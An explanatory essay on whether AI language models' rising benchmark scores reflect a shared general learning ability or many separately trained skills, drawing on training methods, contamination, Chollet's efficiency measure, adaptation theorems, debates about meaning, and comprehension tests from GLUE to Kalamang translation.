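# Progress in AI language understanding and adaptation, and whether it shows general learning

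## The question and the concepts it needs

Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and, in most cases, train further to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. Over the past few years they have become much better at answering questions that depend on the meaning of a text, and at handling tasks and surroundings that are new to them or that change while they work. Most researchers accept that the models have improved but disagree about why. A single ability to learn may be growing and raising every test score, or developers may have trained many separate skills at about the same time.

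AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the older kind of system. It played better than any human, but asking it to do anything else made no sense, as the research institute Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could attempt a task that nobody had built it for. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave an example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When someone typed in a list of house prices and floor areas, the model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression.

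Amodei added that the model had never seen "that exact thing" before, which leaves open whether it had seen similar things. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages, and web pages include property listings, price tables and statistics homework. The model may have had a general ability to continue numerical patterns, or it may have seen enough examples similar to this one. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what its training covered.

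### How developers make a language model

Training begins with a network whose weights, the adjustable strengths of its internal connections, are random numbers. In pre-training, developers feed it text and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). If a text is the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the procedure adjusts $\theta$ to raise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

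averaged over the whole collection of texts, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out. In words: the model should give a high probability to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it. The formula mentions no task. Anything that helps with prediction helps the total, whether that is spelling, grammar, facts about France or arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, and at weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

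Supervised fine-tuning turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests, using the same arithmetic on a much smaller set of developer-chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$, and the sum includes $\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ only for the tokens of the answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score reflects human preferences for some tasks, while software can often check the results in mathematics and code. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, describe the practice environments that companies now build for this training. One is a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests. Another is a copy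 of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. A third is a copy of Excel, where the model has to produce a pivot table.

A common family of algorithms used in this method compares several attempts at the same task and, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes, subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. If every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Environment builders therefore look for tasks that the model already solves occasionally; several of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. Because this training starts from something the model can sometimes do already, it is not obvious how much of the resulting skill is new.

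Developers can deliberately teach a model a skill through text prediction, so training does not divide neatly into general text prediction and targeted training afterward. They do this in mid-training, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes as ordinary next-word prediction with the mass of general text replaced by high-quality, task-related data. According to Barber and Denain, labs also use successful attempts from their environments as training examples at this stage.

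After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can still adapt, meaning its behaviour can change in response to new information about its task or surroundings. GPT-2 adapted when it picked up the pattern in the house prices from its input, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### What outsiders cannot see

Companies do most of this privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited and inconsistent openness about training data, partly because companies are protecting trade secrets. Even one supplier's founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say what customers do with the environments they buy.

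That ignorance matters most when someone interprets results from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is contaminated when the training data include its test items or close copies of them, and a model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and count scores inflated by contamination among the benchmarks' main faults.

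Keeping the exact questions out of training does not solve the problem. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that models now handle rewording so well that a developer needs only some money and a description of the type of question on a test to produce similar practice material. This is not strictly "contamination", since no test questions have leaked, but it makes the score much weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

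### Language understanding as something tests can measure

Ni and colleagues divide the linguistic competence that benchmarks aim to test into syntax (how words fit together), semantics (what the sentence means) and pragmatics (what a speaker is doing with it in a given context). In "Ann lent Beth her umbrella because she had to walk home," a reader works out that "she" is Beth by combining the grammar with a fact about umbrellas. A model that correctly answers many questions about such sentences, in wordings that its training did not contain, understands language in the sense that matters for comparing systems.

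Whether the model consciously experiences understanding is a separate question. No score on such a test settles it, and the dispute about general learning does not depend on the answer.

### New examples, new tasks and changing rules

The distribution of training data is how often each kind of case appears in it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions a system trained on and those it now meets. The textbook way to test a trained network is to hold back a random portion of its training data, which guarantees no shift. Everything else is then called "out of distribution". *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that two categories are too few, because a case can lie a little way outside the training data or a very long way. shash42 likewise treats generalisation as a matter of how far a system can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen.

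Besides distance, it matters whether the rule for a task changes, and when. Suppose a developer has trained a model to process expense claims at one firm, and let $r$ be the rule that determines the right decision on each claim. An unseen claim under the same $r$ is a new example of a known task. The model faces a new task if it moves to a second firm with different software and a different rule $s$, which it has to work out from a manual, from past decisions or by trying things. If the first firm instead cuts its hotel limit without telling anyone, the rule changes from $r$ to some $r'$ while the model is working, and the only sign may be that claims start being rejected.

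Unlike the move to the second firm, a midway change requires the model to detect that evidence it has already collected no longer applies, and to stop doing what had worked. A system could be good at learning $s$ from scratch and still keep applying $r$ long after the switch.

Whether something counts as a new task or a new example depends on how the task is described. Approving claims at the second firm is a new task if the original task was "approve claims at this firm", but only another example if it was "follow written office rules". Both descriptions are fair, so people who disagree about whether a model has done anything new may only be describing the task at different levels of generality.

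### Two readings of the same progress

Epoch AI describes the disagreement as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world (the shared-ability reading), a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world (the separate-skills reading), models have many unrelated abilities that each need separate work. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that do many things and developers put in the effort to build them. Both worlds are extremes, and the truth could easily lie between them.

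Amodei argued for the shared-ability reading in his conversation with Patel. He said that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalised poorly to other text, and that broad generalisation came only when GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, from competition mathematics to code to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds varied training environments to get generalisation, rather than to teach every skill one by one. Amodei is in a position to know what his company trains on, though he also has an interest in the answer.

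Patel had argued the other side two months earlier, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He reasons that if labs were close to building a system that learns as people do, they would not need to "bake in" Excel and web browsing, since people do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. He gives the example of a biologist whose work includes judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that a human worker needs no such training pipeline, and that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. He considers the reply that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it on the job. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks that in most jobs too much of the skill is specific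 to the workplace.

The labs' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world and counts the spending as evidence for it, but allows that labs could be buying specialised environments and still getting excellent generalisation from them. *TRON* (2026) takes a position in between. It presents 520 training environments for visual reasoning, which aim to cover so many underlying capabilities that whichever one an unseen task demands is "likely already in the mix". If that works, a model will succeed at new tasks by combining capabilities it has already trained on. One could call this general learning or a large collection of skills, and it is consistent with the separate-skills reading.

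Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate two claims that are easily confused. Generality is breadth of performance, defined as the average score $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$, where $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$ and $Q$ describes how often each task comes up. Realism is the further claim that a hidden property $I(M)$, a list of $k$ numbers, causes the scores through a function $g_t$ for each task, so that $f_M(t) = g_t(I(M))$. This equation can express both readings. If $k = 1$, every score depends on the same number, which is the strictest form of the shared-ability reading. If $k$ is large and each task depends on its own entry in the list, the equation describes separate skills.

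Dhar and colleagues think that evaluation needs only the average. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who optimises over all three sports gets a versatile robot. The one who settles on handball and badminton gets a robot that fails when polo is added. The one who looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" finds that no finite list of numbers can reconcile what the sports demand. The example shows that a developer can pursue breadth without assuming a common cause, but it cannot show that language models lack one, because the third engineer's failure is stipulated.

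The answer affects how much progress costs. Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world, developers must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and broad improvement lasts as long as the investment does. A shared ability would bring some of those gains at no extra cost.

### What each reading predicts

| | Shared-ability reading | Separate-skills reading |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Success declines gradually with distance from training, and models that lead on familiar tasks also lead on strange ones | Success where trained skills, alone or in combination, cover the task; a steep drop elsewhere |
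| Training on one skill | Skills that look unrelated improve as well | Gains stay with that skill and its close relatives |
| Correlations between scores | High even among models of the same period, and on tests that nobody prepared for | High while developers push many skills at once; weaker where their priorities differ or nobody has trained for the test |

A high score, taken alone, fits both columns. So does a rise in many scores at once.

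Two statistical models of benchmark scores in *AI Cartography* (2026) help interpret the row on correlations. In the first, a single general factor accounts for all the correlation between scores. AI model $i$'s score on item $j$ is $y_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$, where $g_i$ is one number per AI model, $\lambda_j$ is the item's weight and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. In the second, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and the abilities are uncorrelated. This is stricter than the separate-skills reading, which predicts positive correlations because developers work on all the skills together. Rejecting the second model therefore doesn't rule out the separate-skills reading.

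Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, lists several ways scores on different benchmarks could correlate without a shared mechanism. Developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, so early models do badly at everything and late ones do well. Models train on overlapping collections of web text. Labs also optimise their models for known benchmarks, which has no counterpart in human intelligence testing, where these methods originated. Epoch AI similarly warns about data that span many years, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

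### How well different evidence can separate them

Training experiments come closest to a direct test. A researcher trains a model on only one skill and measures whether its other skills change. If they do, the training caused the change. The weakness of these experiments is scale, since few people outside the large labs can run them on a leading model.

Unfamiliar environments and changing rules test a model where its prepared skills should no longer be enough, and this is where readings of AI progress differ most. Such tests work only while they stay unfamiliar, because developers can train for a published format. The harness (the software that passes the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions) can also do part of the adapting, and the score then reflects the model and harness together. Research on how a trained system adapts helps explain these scores because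 it examines the process as well as the result.

Language tests cover more models and more years than most other evidence, but most of them present new examples of known tasks. Both readings predict success on such tasks, so these tests do little to distinguish them. Statistics on the scores have the same weakness, as well as the problems on Krakauer's list. Epoch AI proposes a better use of these statistics, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether it follows the general factor. This is difficult because, as Epoch AI also notes, nobody outside a lab knows what is unusual for a model.

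Real work involves surprises that no test designer planned and rules that change without notice. But colleagues correct mistakes and employers choose which jobs to hand over, so the model's own contribution is hard to isolate. Theory can define what would count as success, as François Chollet does when he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, but it cannot establish which interpretation is true of any actual system. Expert judgement is also limited, because the people who know what the training covered mostly work for the companies that sell the models. Experts who disagree about whether "artificial general intelligence" is near may also be using different definitions of it.

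## Theory: what successful adaptation would prove

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

A system can become good at a task because it learns well, or because its developers gave it an enormous amount to learn from. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that only the first is evidence of intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test departs from the practice. For a learner that reliably reaches the required skill, each task adds

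$$\text{value of the skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

to the score, which is then averaged over the tasks.

All three quantities refer to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge $P$ is the share of that program that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience $E$ is the total relevant information the learner gets from the examples, counting only what is still new to it at each one. Generalisation difficulty $GD$ is the share of the program still missing after combining the learner's starting state with the simplest program that gets every practice example right. If that simplest program also passes the test, $GD$ is zero and the task required no generalisation.

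In an invented example, two learners both end up deciding 95 per cent of a firm's expense claims correctly. Both start with $P = 0.2$ and face $GD = 0.4$. The quick one gets there after ten past claims, with $E = 0.4$. The slow one needs a hundred because it keeps failing to absorb the information in the early claims. Chollet's sum counts that information again each time the learner meets it without having absorbed it, which brings the slow learner's $E$ to 1.8. The ratio is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ for the quick learner and $0.4/2.0 = 0.2$ for the slow one. Their skill is the same, so an examiner who sees only their decisions can't tell them apart.

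A developer could also write the firm's rules into the system before it starts. Then $P$ is close to 1, $GD$ is close to 0, and the score is close to 0 however good the decisions are. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in either way, with prior knowledge or with data. His extreme example is a lookup table that answers each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. Given unlimited practice data, it could master any video game. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

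It is hard to say what score a language model should get. Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the frozen network it produces as only its output. That made sense for a network that played one game. But a language model keeps adapting to its input after training, so one could equally treat the trained model as the learner and count everything it absorbed in training as prior knowledge, which would move a huge quantity from $E$ to $P$. Nobody can calculate the score either way, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program and outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Chollet instead approximated the idea with a test, which became ARC-AGI.

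An obvious objection is that only results matter, since an employer with a backlog of claims has no reason to care how many examples the system needed. Dhar and colleagues, who want evaluation to measure breadth of performance, add that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. But these votes don't measure learning efficiency, so the difference in rankings shows only that the two tests measure different things.

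Chollet concedes part of the objection, writing that skill is the right measure if the system's whole purpose is to handle the task as first specified. He also says that his is not the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at all. The remaining disagreement is about situations that nobody planned for. If the second firm has only ten past decisions to show, probably only the quick learner will be useful there. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to care about efficiency wherever experience is scarce or expensive.

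### An upper limit on error after a shift

Chollet's definition gives no forecast of how a trained system will do when its data change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a forecast of a limited kind. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to work for a new user. Let $h$ be the filter, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate on the old email (the source) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the new email (the target). Then

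$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda .$$

The distance $d$ depends on the family of filters that the developer is choosing from. Take any two filters in the family and ask how often they disagree with each other, first on old email and then on new. The largest change in that rate, over all pairs, is $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the two error rates of the best single filter for both kinds of email together. (In practice $d$ has to be estimated from samples, which adds a fourth term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

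Suppose the filter is wrong on 4 per cent of old email, the distance is 0.3 and the best joint filter has error rates adding up to 0.05. The ceiling is $0.04 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.24$, so the filter will be wrong on at most 24 per cent of the new user's email.

The proof takes three steps. First, the filter's error on new email is at most the best joint filter's error there plus the rate at which the two filters disagree there. Second, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than on old email. Third, the rate at which they disagree on old email is at most the sum of their errors there.

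Most of the slack comes from the second step, which uses the largest change over all pairs of filters, although only one pair matters. Suppose the new user gets much longer messages. One filter in the family marks everything over 100 words as spam, and another marks everything over 1,000 words. They disagree on 5 per cent of the old messages and 85 per cent of the new ones, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is at least 0.8 and the ceiling rises to 0.89 or more. But if the filter in use ignores length, its error may still be 4 per cent.

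A high ceiling gives no assurance that adaptation will succeed, but it doesn't predict failure. The ceiling also depends on choices unrelated to the filter's behaviour. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the same adaptation problem has two different distances, and *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) derives ceilings without $\lambda$. For a large neural network, the family of possible predictors is so rich that some pair will usually show a big change, so this kind of ceiling is least informative for the systems people most want to know about.

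The term $\lambda$ matters more when the rules change. Suppose the firm cuts its hotel limit, which reverses the right decision on 30 per cent of claims. The claims look the same as before, so $d$ is zero. But any fixed predictor that sees only the claim must get each of those decisions wrong under one rule or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. A system can avoid this error only by using other evidence of the change in its input, such as a run of recent rejections. Staying accurate through such a change is therefore a stronger finding than doing well on a fresh batch of claims under the old limit.

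### What an agent must know to survive every shift

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) suppose that a system copes with changes and work out what it must have learned. They conclude that it has learned a causal model, which records which variables influence which, and how strongly, and can be used to predict what happens when someone interferes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, and only a causal model distinguishes the two cases.

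The agent in their theorem observes some variables and makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on the state of the environment. They assume:

- The decision does not affect the environment, as when a program labels a photograph.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed policy would always do.
- The agent is told what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions.
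- Its regret, which is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy, stays below some $\delta$ for every local change to every environment variable and for every random mixture of such changes.

Telling the agent what has changed makes its job easier. An agent that has to notice the change for itself still needs all the knowledge that the easier version requires.

Under these conditions, except in some finely tuned cases, anyone who can look up the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if $\delta = 0$. For small $\delta$, the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

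The proof works by finding the point at which a decision flips. Suppose a treatment is worth giving exactly when a patient's chance of having a disease is above one half, and a doctor has to decide without any test results. We want to know what chance $q$ the doctor's decisions imply for an ordinary patient. Tell the doctor that an accident has infected a fraction $p$ of patients at random, and raise $p$ until the doctor starts treating. If that happens at $p = 1/3$, then

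$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}q = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so } q = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If forcing a change in a second variable, such as diet, moves the flipping point, the doctor decides as if diet were a cause of the disease. Enough tests of this kind make it possible to recover the whole model. Richens and Everitt's own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

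### From new conditions to new goals

The first assumption excludes most of what people call agents, because an agent's actions usually change its surroundings. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title claims the same result "even under mediation", that is, without this assumption. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows actions to have effects, and varies the agent's goals while keeping the environment the same.

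Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. Let $P$ now stand for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

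$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth for goals of up to 51 steps, and within about 0.05 for goals of up to 201 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must have better information about its world, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof again uses either-or choices. Suppose a robot can satisfy its goal in one of two ways: push a sticking door $n$ times and have it open on at most $k$ pushes, or push it $n$ times and have it open on more than $k$. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot commits to the more likely one, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that care only about the next step are an exception, because such an agent can be optimal while its choices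 provide no information about the probabilities.

The theorem gives some support to the shared-ability reading. The proof requires the agent to succeed at only $n$ particular goals, and the model extracted from those would in principle serve for any other goal in the same environment. On this account, a developer who trains an agent on a modest set of tasks could get it to do many more. But the theorem covers one environment at a time, so it gives no reason to expect a good model of a chessboard to help with French. It also does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out, because the proof shows only that the agent's choices contain the information.

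Adapting to new conditions requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If two quantities always move together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one drives the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed probabilities, so it does not cover a hotel limit that changes halfway through the work.

### Why a benchmark score does not meet the premises

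These theorems don't show that a system has a model of the world just because it did well on a test of adaptation. They require good performance on every shift or every goal in a very large set, and a benchmark samples only a few. A system that had memorised the answers to 200 test tasks would get full marks and might know nothing about anything else.

Average scores are also a problem, because a model that scores 90 per cent on those 200 tasks may have failed completely on 20 of them. Those failures would make $\delta = 1$ in the 2025 theorem, so the denominator under the square root would be zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether average performance might be enough by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the method still recovered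 the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents handled longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment had only 20 states, all fully visible, whereas much of what matters in an office is hidden.

I think the theorems are more useful in their contrapositive form: if an agent lacks a good model of its environment, it must do badly on some shift or goal. This gives testers a reason to keep looking for failures after a good average score. We need experiments to find out whether real networks learn the laws behind their data.

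Even complete success would leave Chollet's question open. An agent that met every premise would have accurate knowledge of its environment, but the proofs don't limit how much data it used to acquire that knowledge, so it could still be a slow learner that had trained on a very large amount of data.

### Whether text can teach meaning

A different argument holds that no amount of success with text could show understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they take to be the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its data includes the forms but not what speakers use them to communicate.

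They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the messages that it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has just invented, it replies with a vague compliment, which is good enough. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

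A language model has read accounts by millions of people, many of them about bears, while the octopus had read the letters of only two. The model can often give sensible advice on a question like the islander's, which weakens the example as a prediction about what text-trained systems will be unable to do. It doesn't weaken the philosophical claim, because Bender and Koller can reply that the advice is still form, and that the islander supplies the meaning when she reads it.

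Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning has to come from a link to objects. On their view it comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of words that nobody learns by looking at the thing they name. A model could learn relations between concepts from text, which is full of them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the difficulty that such theories usually still need some contact with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

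Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters and argue that a model may acquire it from other people's use of words. Their example is a speaker who has only heard of the mathematician Peano from others. The one thing she believes about him is false, yet when she says "Peano" she refers to him, because she belongs to a community that uses the name for him. The text a model trains on comes from the same community and has the same history of use. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, a condition that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Whether a language model can have such an intention is about as hard to settle as whether its words refer. A 2022 survey of researchers in the field, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, found that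 about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained on form alone, and many current systems no longer fit that description. Training on captioned images pairs the word "coconut" with pictures of coconuts, which is like letting the octopus in their thought experiment see what the word refers to. A model that writes a program and runs it can find out whether its prediction that the program will crash was right. A sceptic can say that pixels and error messages are just more symbols, but one could say the same of the signals that reach a human brain from the eyes, so this objection would also count against human understanding.

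Interaction can provide evidence about causes that images don't. Richens and Everitt explain that observing two variables together generally doesn't reveal which causes the other without further assumptions, while intervening on one can. A text-only model has some access to such evidence, but only where people have written down what happened when they pushed, mixed or switched off something. If a firm changed its hotel limit this morning, there may be no written record of it yet, but a system that can submit a claim and see whether it is returned can get evidence that no archive of text contains.

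## Tests of language comprehension

Researchers can measure how often a model interprets sentences correctly without settling the philosophical question of what its words mean. They have done so on a large scale since 2018. Models outscored people on the first of these tests within a year or two, so researchers now learn more by testing a model on a language that barely appears in its training data.

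### How models passed the early tests

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine English tasks into a single score. In one task, the model decides whether a review is favourable. In another, textual entailment, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. Ni and colleagues describe earlier systems as good at one narrow task and unable to apply what they had learned to another. Some GLUE tasks had few training examples, which favoured models that could use knowledge from elsewhere.

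Google's BERT, one such model, first learned to fill in missing words in a large collection of text, and developers then trained it briefly on each task. Within about a year, BERT and models built on it had overtaken the human score on GLUE. But the test items were new examples of known tasks, drawn from the same collections as the training items, so a crude rule that happened to work in training would usually work in the test too.

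McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) reported a rule of this kind in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In a standard training set for entailment, the second sentence of a pair usually follows from the first if all its words appear there. They built a test called HANS in which that cue is wrong half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT got 84 per cent of ordinary test items right. On HANS, it got nearly every item right when the cue was correct, but fewer than one in five when it was misleading. BERT did much better after McCoy and colleagues added pairs like those in HANS to the training data, as the separate-skills reading would predict.

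SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks, and in January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on it, compared with 89.8 for people. One of its tasks used Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave the first example in 1972. The earlier example, "Ann lent Beth her umbrella because she had to walk home", becomes a Winograd schema when paired with a version that ends "because she had a spare", where "she" is Ann. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a model should need some knowledge of umbrellas and lending to get both right.

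Models could solve some schemas through word associations alone. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a model can pick the lions because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. WinoGrande (2019) offered 44,000 new problems and used an algorithm to remove those that simple word associations could solve. Models had reached about 90 per cent on versions of the original schemas. On WinoGrande, the best systems of that year scored between 59 and 79 per cent, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94 per cent.

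These tests were all in English. XTREME (2020) covered 40 languages from 12 families, and Ni and colleagues report that scores fell considerably when models moved from English to languages that build long words out of many parts. Later tests became broader and more open-ended. For one of them, BIG-Bench, 442 researchers contributed 204 tasks. Researchers often had GPT-4 mark free-form answers. Ni and colleagues warn that this can become circular, because a model may give higher marks to writing that resembles its own.

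Each of these tests was useful until models passed it or someone found a shortcut. The shared-ability reading explains why a model trained to fill in missing words could do nine different tasks, while the separate-skills reading explains why BERT failed on HANS until it had trained on similar items. Newer models easily handle sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor, but their training data also includes a lot of text about HANS.

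### Two ways to ask about grammar

Researchers have used the same 80 sentences to test whether models have mastered English grammar and reached opposite conclusions. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave the sentences to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT. The sentences covered eight constructions, including subject-verb agreement and adjective order, and half were ungrammatical. The researchers asked each model ten times whether each sentence was correct. The models tended to answer "yes" and often gave different answers when asked about the same sentence again. People were more accurate and more consistent.

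Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) tested the models without asking them questions. They paired ungrammatical sentences with grammatical versions and compared the total log-probability a model assigned to each, which is the quantity that pre-training raises. They counted the model as right if it gave the grammatical version the higher total. The models did well overall by this measure, and their probabilities also followed finer variations in how people judged the sentences.

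An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the log-odds of a model answering "yes" are $b + g$, where $b$ is its general bias towards "yes" and $g$ is its response to the grammar of the sentence. Let $b = 2$, with $g = 1$ for good sentences and $g = -1$ for bad ones. The chance of "yes" is 95 per cent for a good sentence and 73 per cent for a bad one. If the software samples each answer from these probabilities, asking about a bad sentence ten times will produce about seven "yes" answers and three "no". The model looks biased and unstable, although $g$ always separates good sentences from bad ones. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves removes $b$, because this involves no yes-or-no question.

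Dentella and her co-authors replied that testing models on pairs of sentences sets an easier standard for them than for people, who had to judge one sentence at a time. A person who can only say which of two sentences is better has shown less than one who can also say that a sentence is wrong. But the comparison is probably the better measure of what a model has learned from text, since answering "Is this grammatical?" also requires the model to understand the question and decide how bad a sentence must be to count as ungrammatical.

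All of these sentences were in English, which makes up much of the training data, so a model's mastery of them is consistent with either reading of AI progress. A language nearly absent from the training data is a better test of learning.

### Learning a language from a book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), virtually no presence on the web. A linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) put material from the grammar into a model's input and asked for translations between Kalamang and English. This tests in-context learning and, because the book runs to about 100,000 words and symbols, whether a model can use a very long document.

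Models did learn to translate to some extent. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of the book the models had learned from. They separated the example sentences with translations and the word pairs from the grammatical explanations. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

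| In the model's input | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up four fifths of the text but help much less than the examples. When translating into English, the model did slightly better without them. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples and word pairs, but only 0.7 points higher than with the example sentences and their glosses. A gloss is a line of notes under a sentence that labels each part. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, for example, *sor=at* is glossed as "fish=OBJ", where OBJ marks the object of the verb. Because glosses are themselves a compact form of grammatical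 explanation, the result applies to long passages of prose and does not show that grammar is unhelpful.

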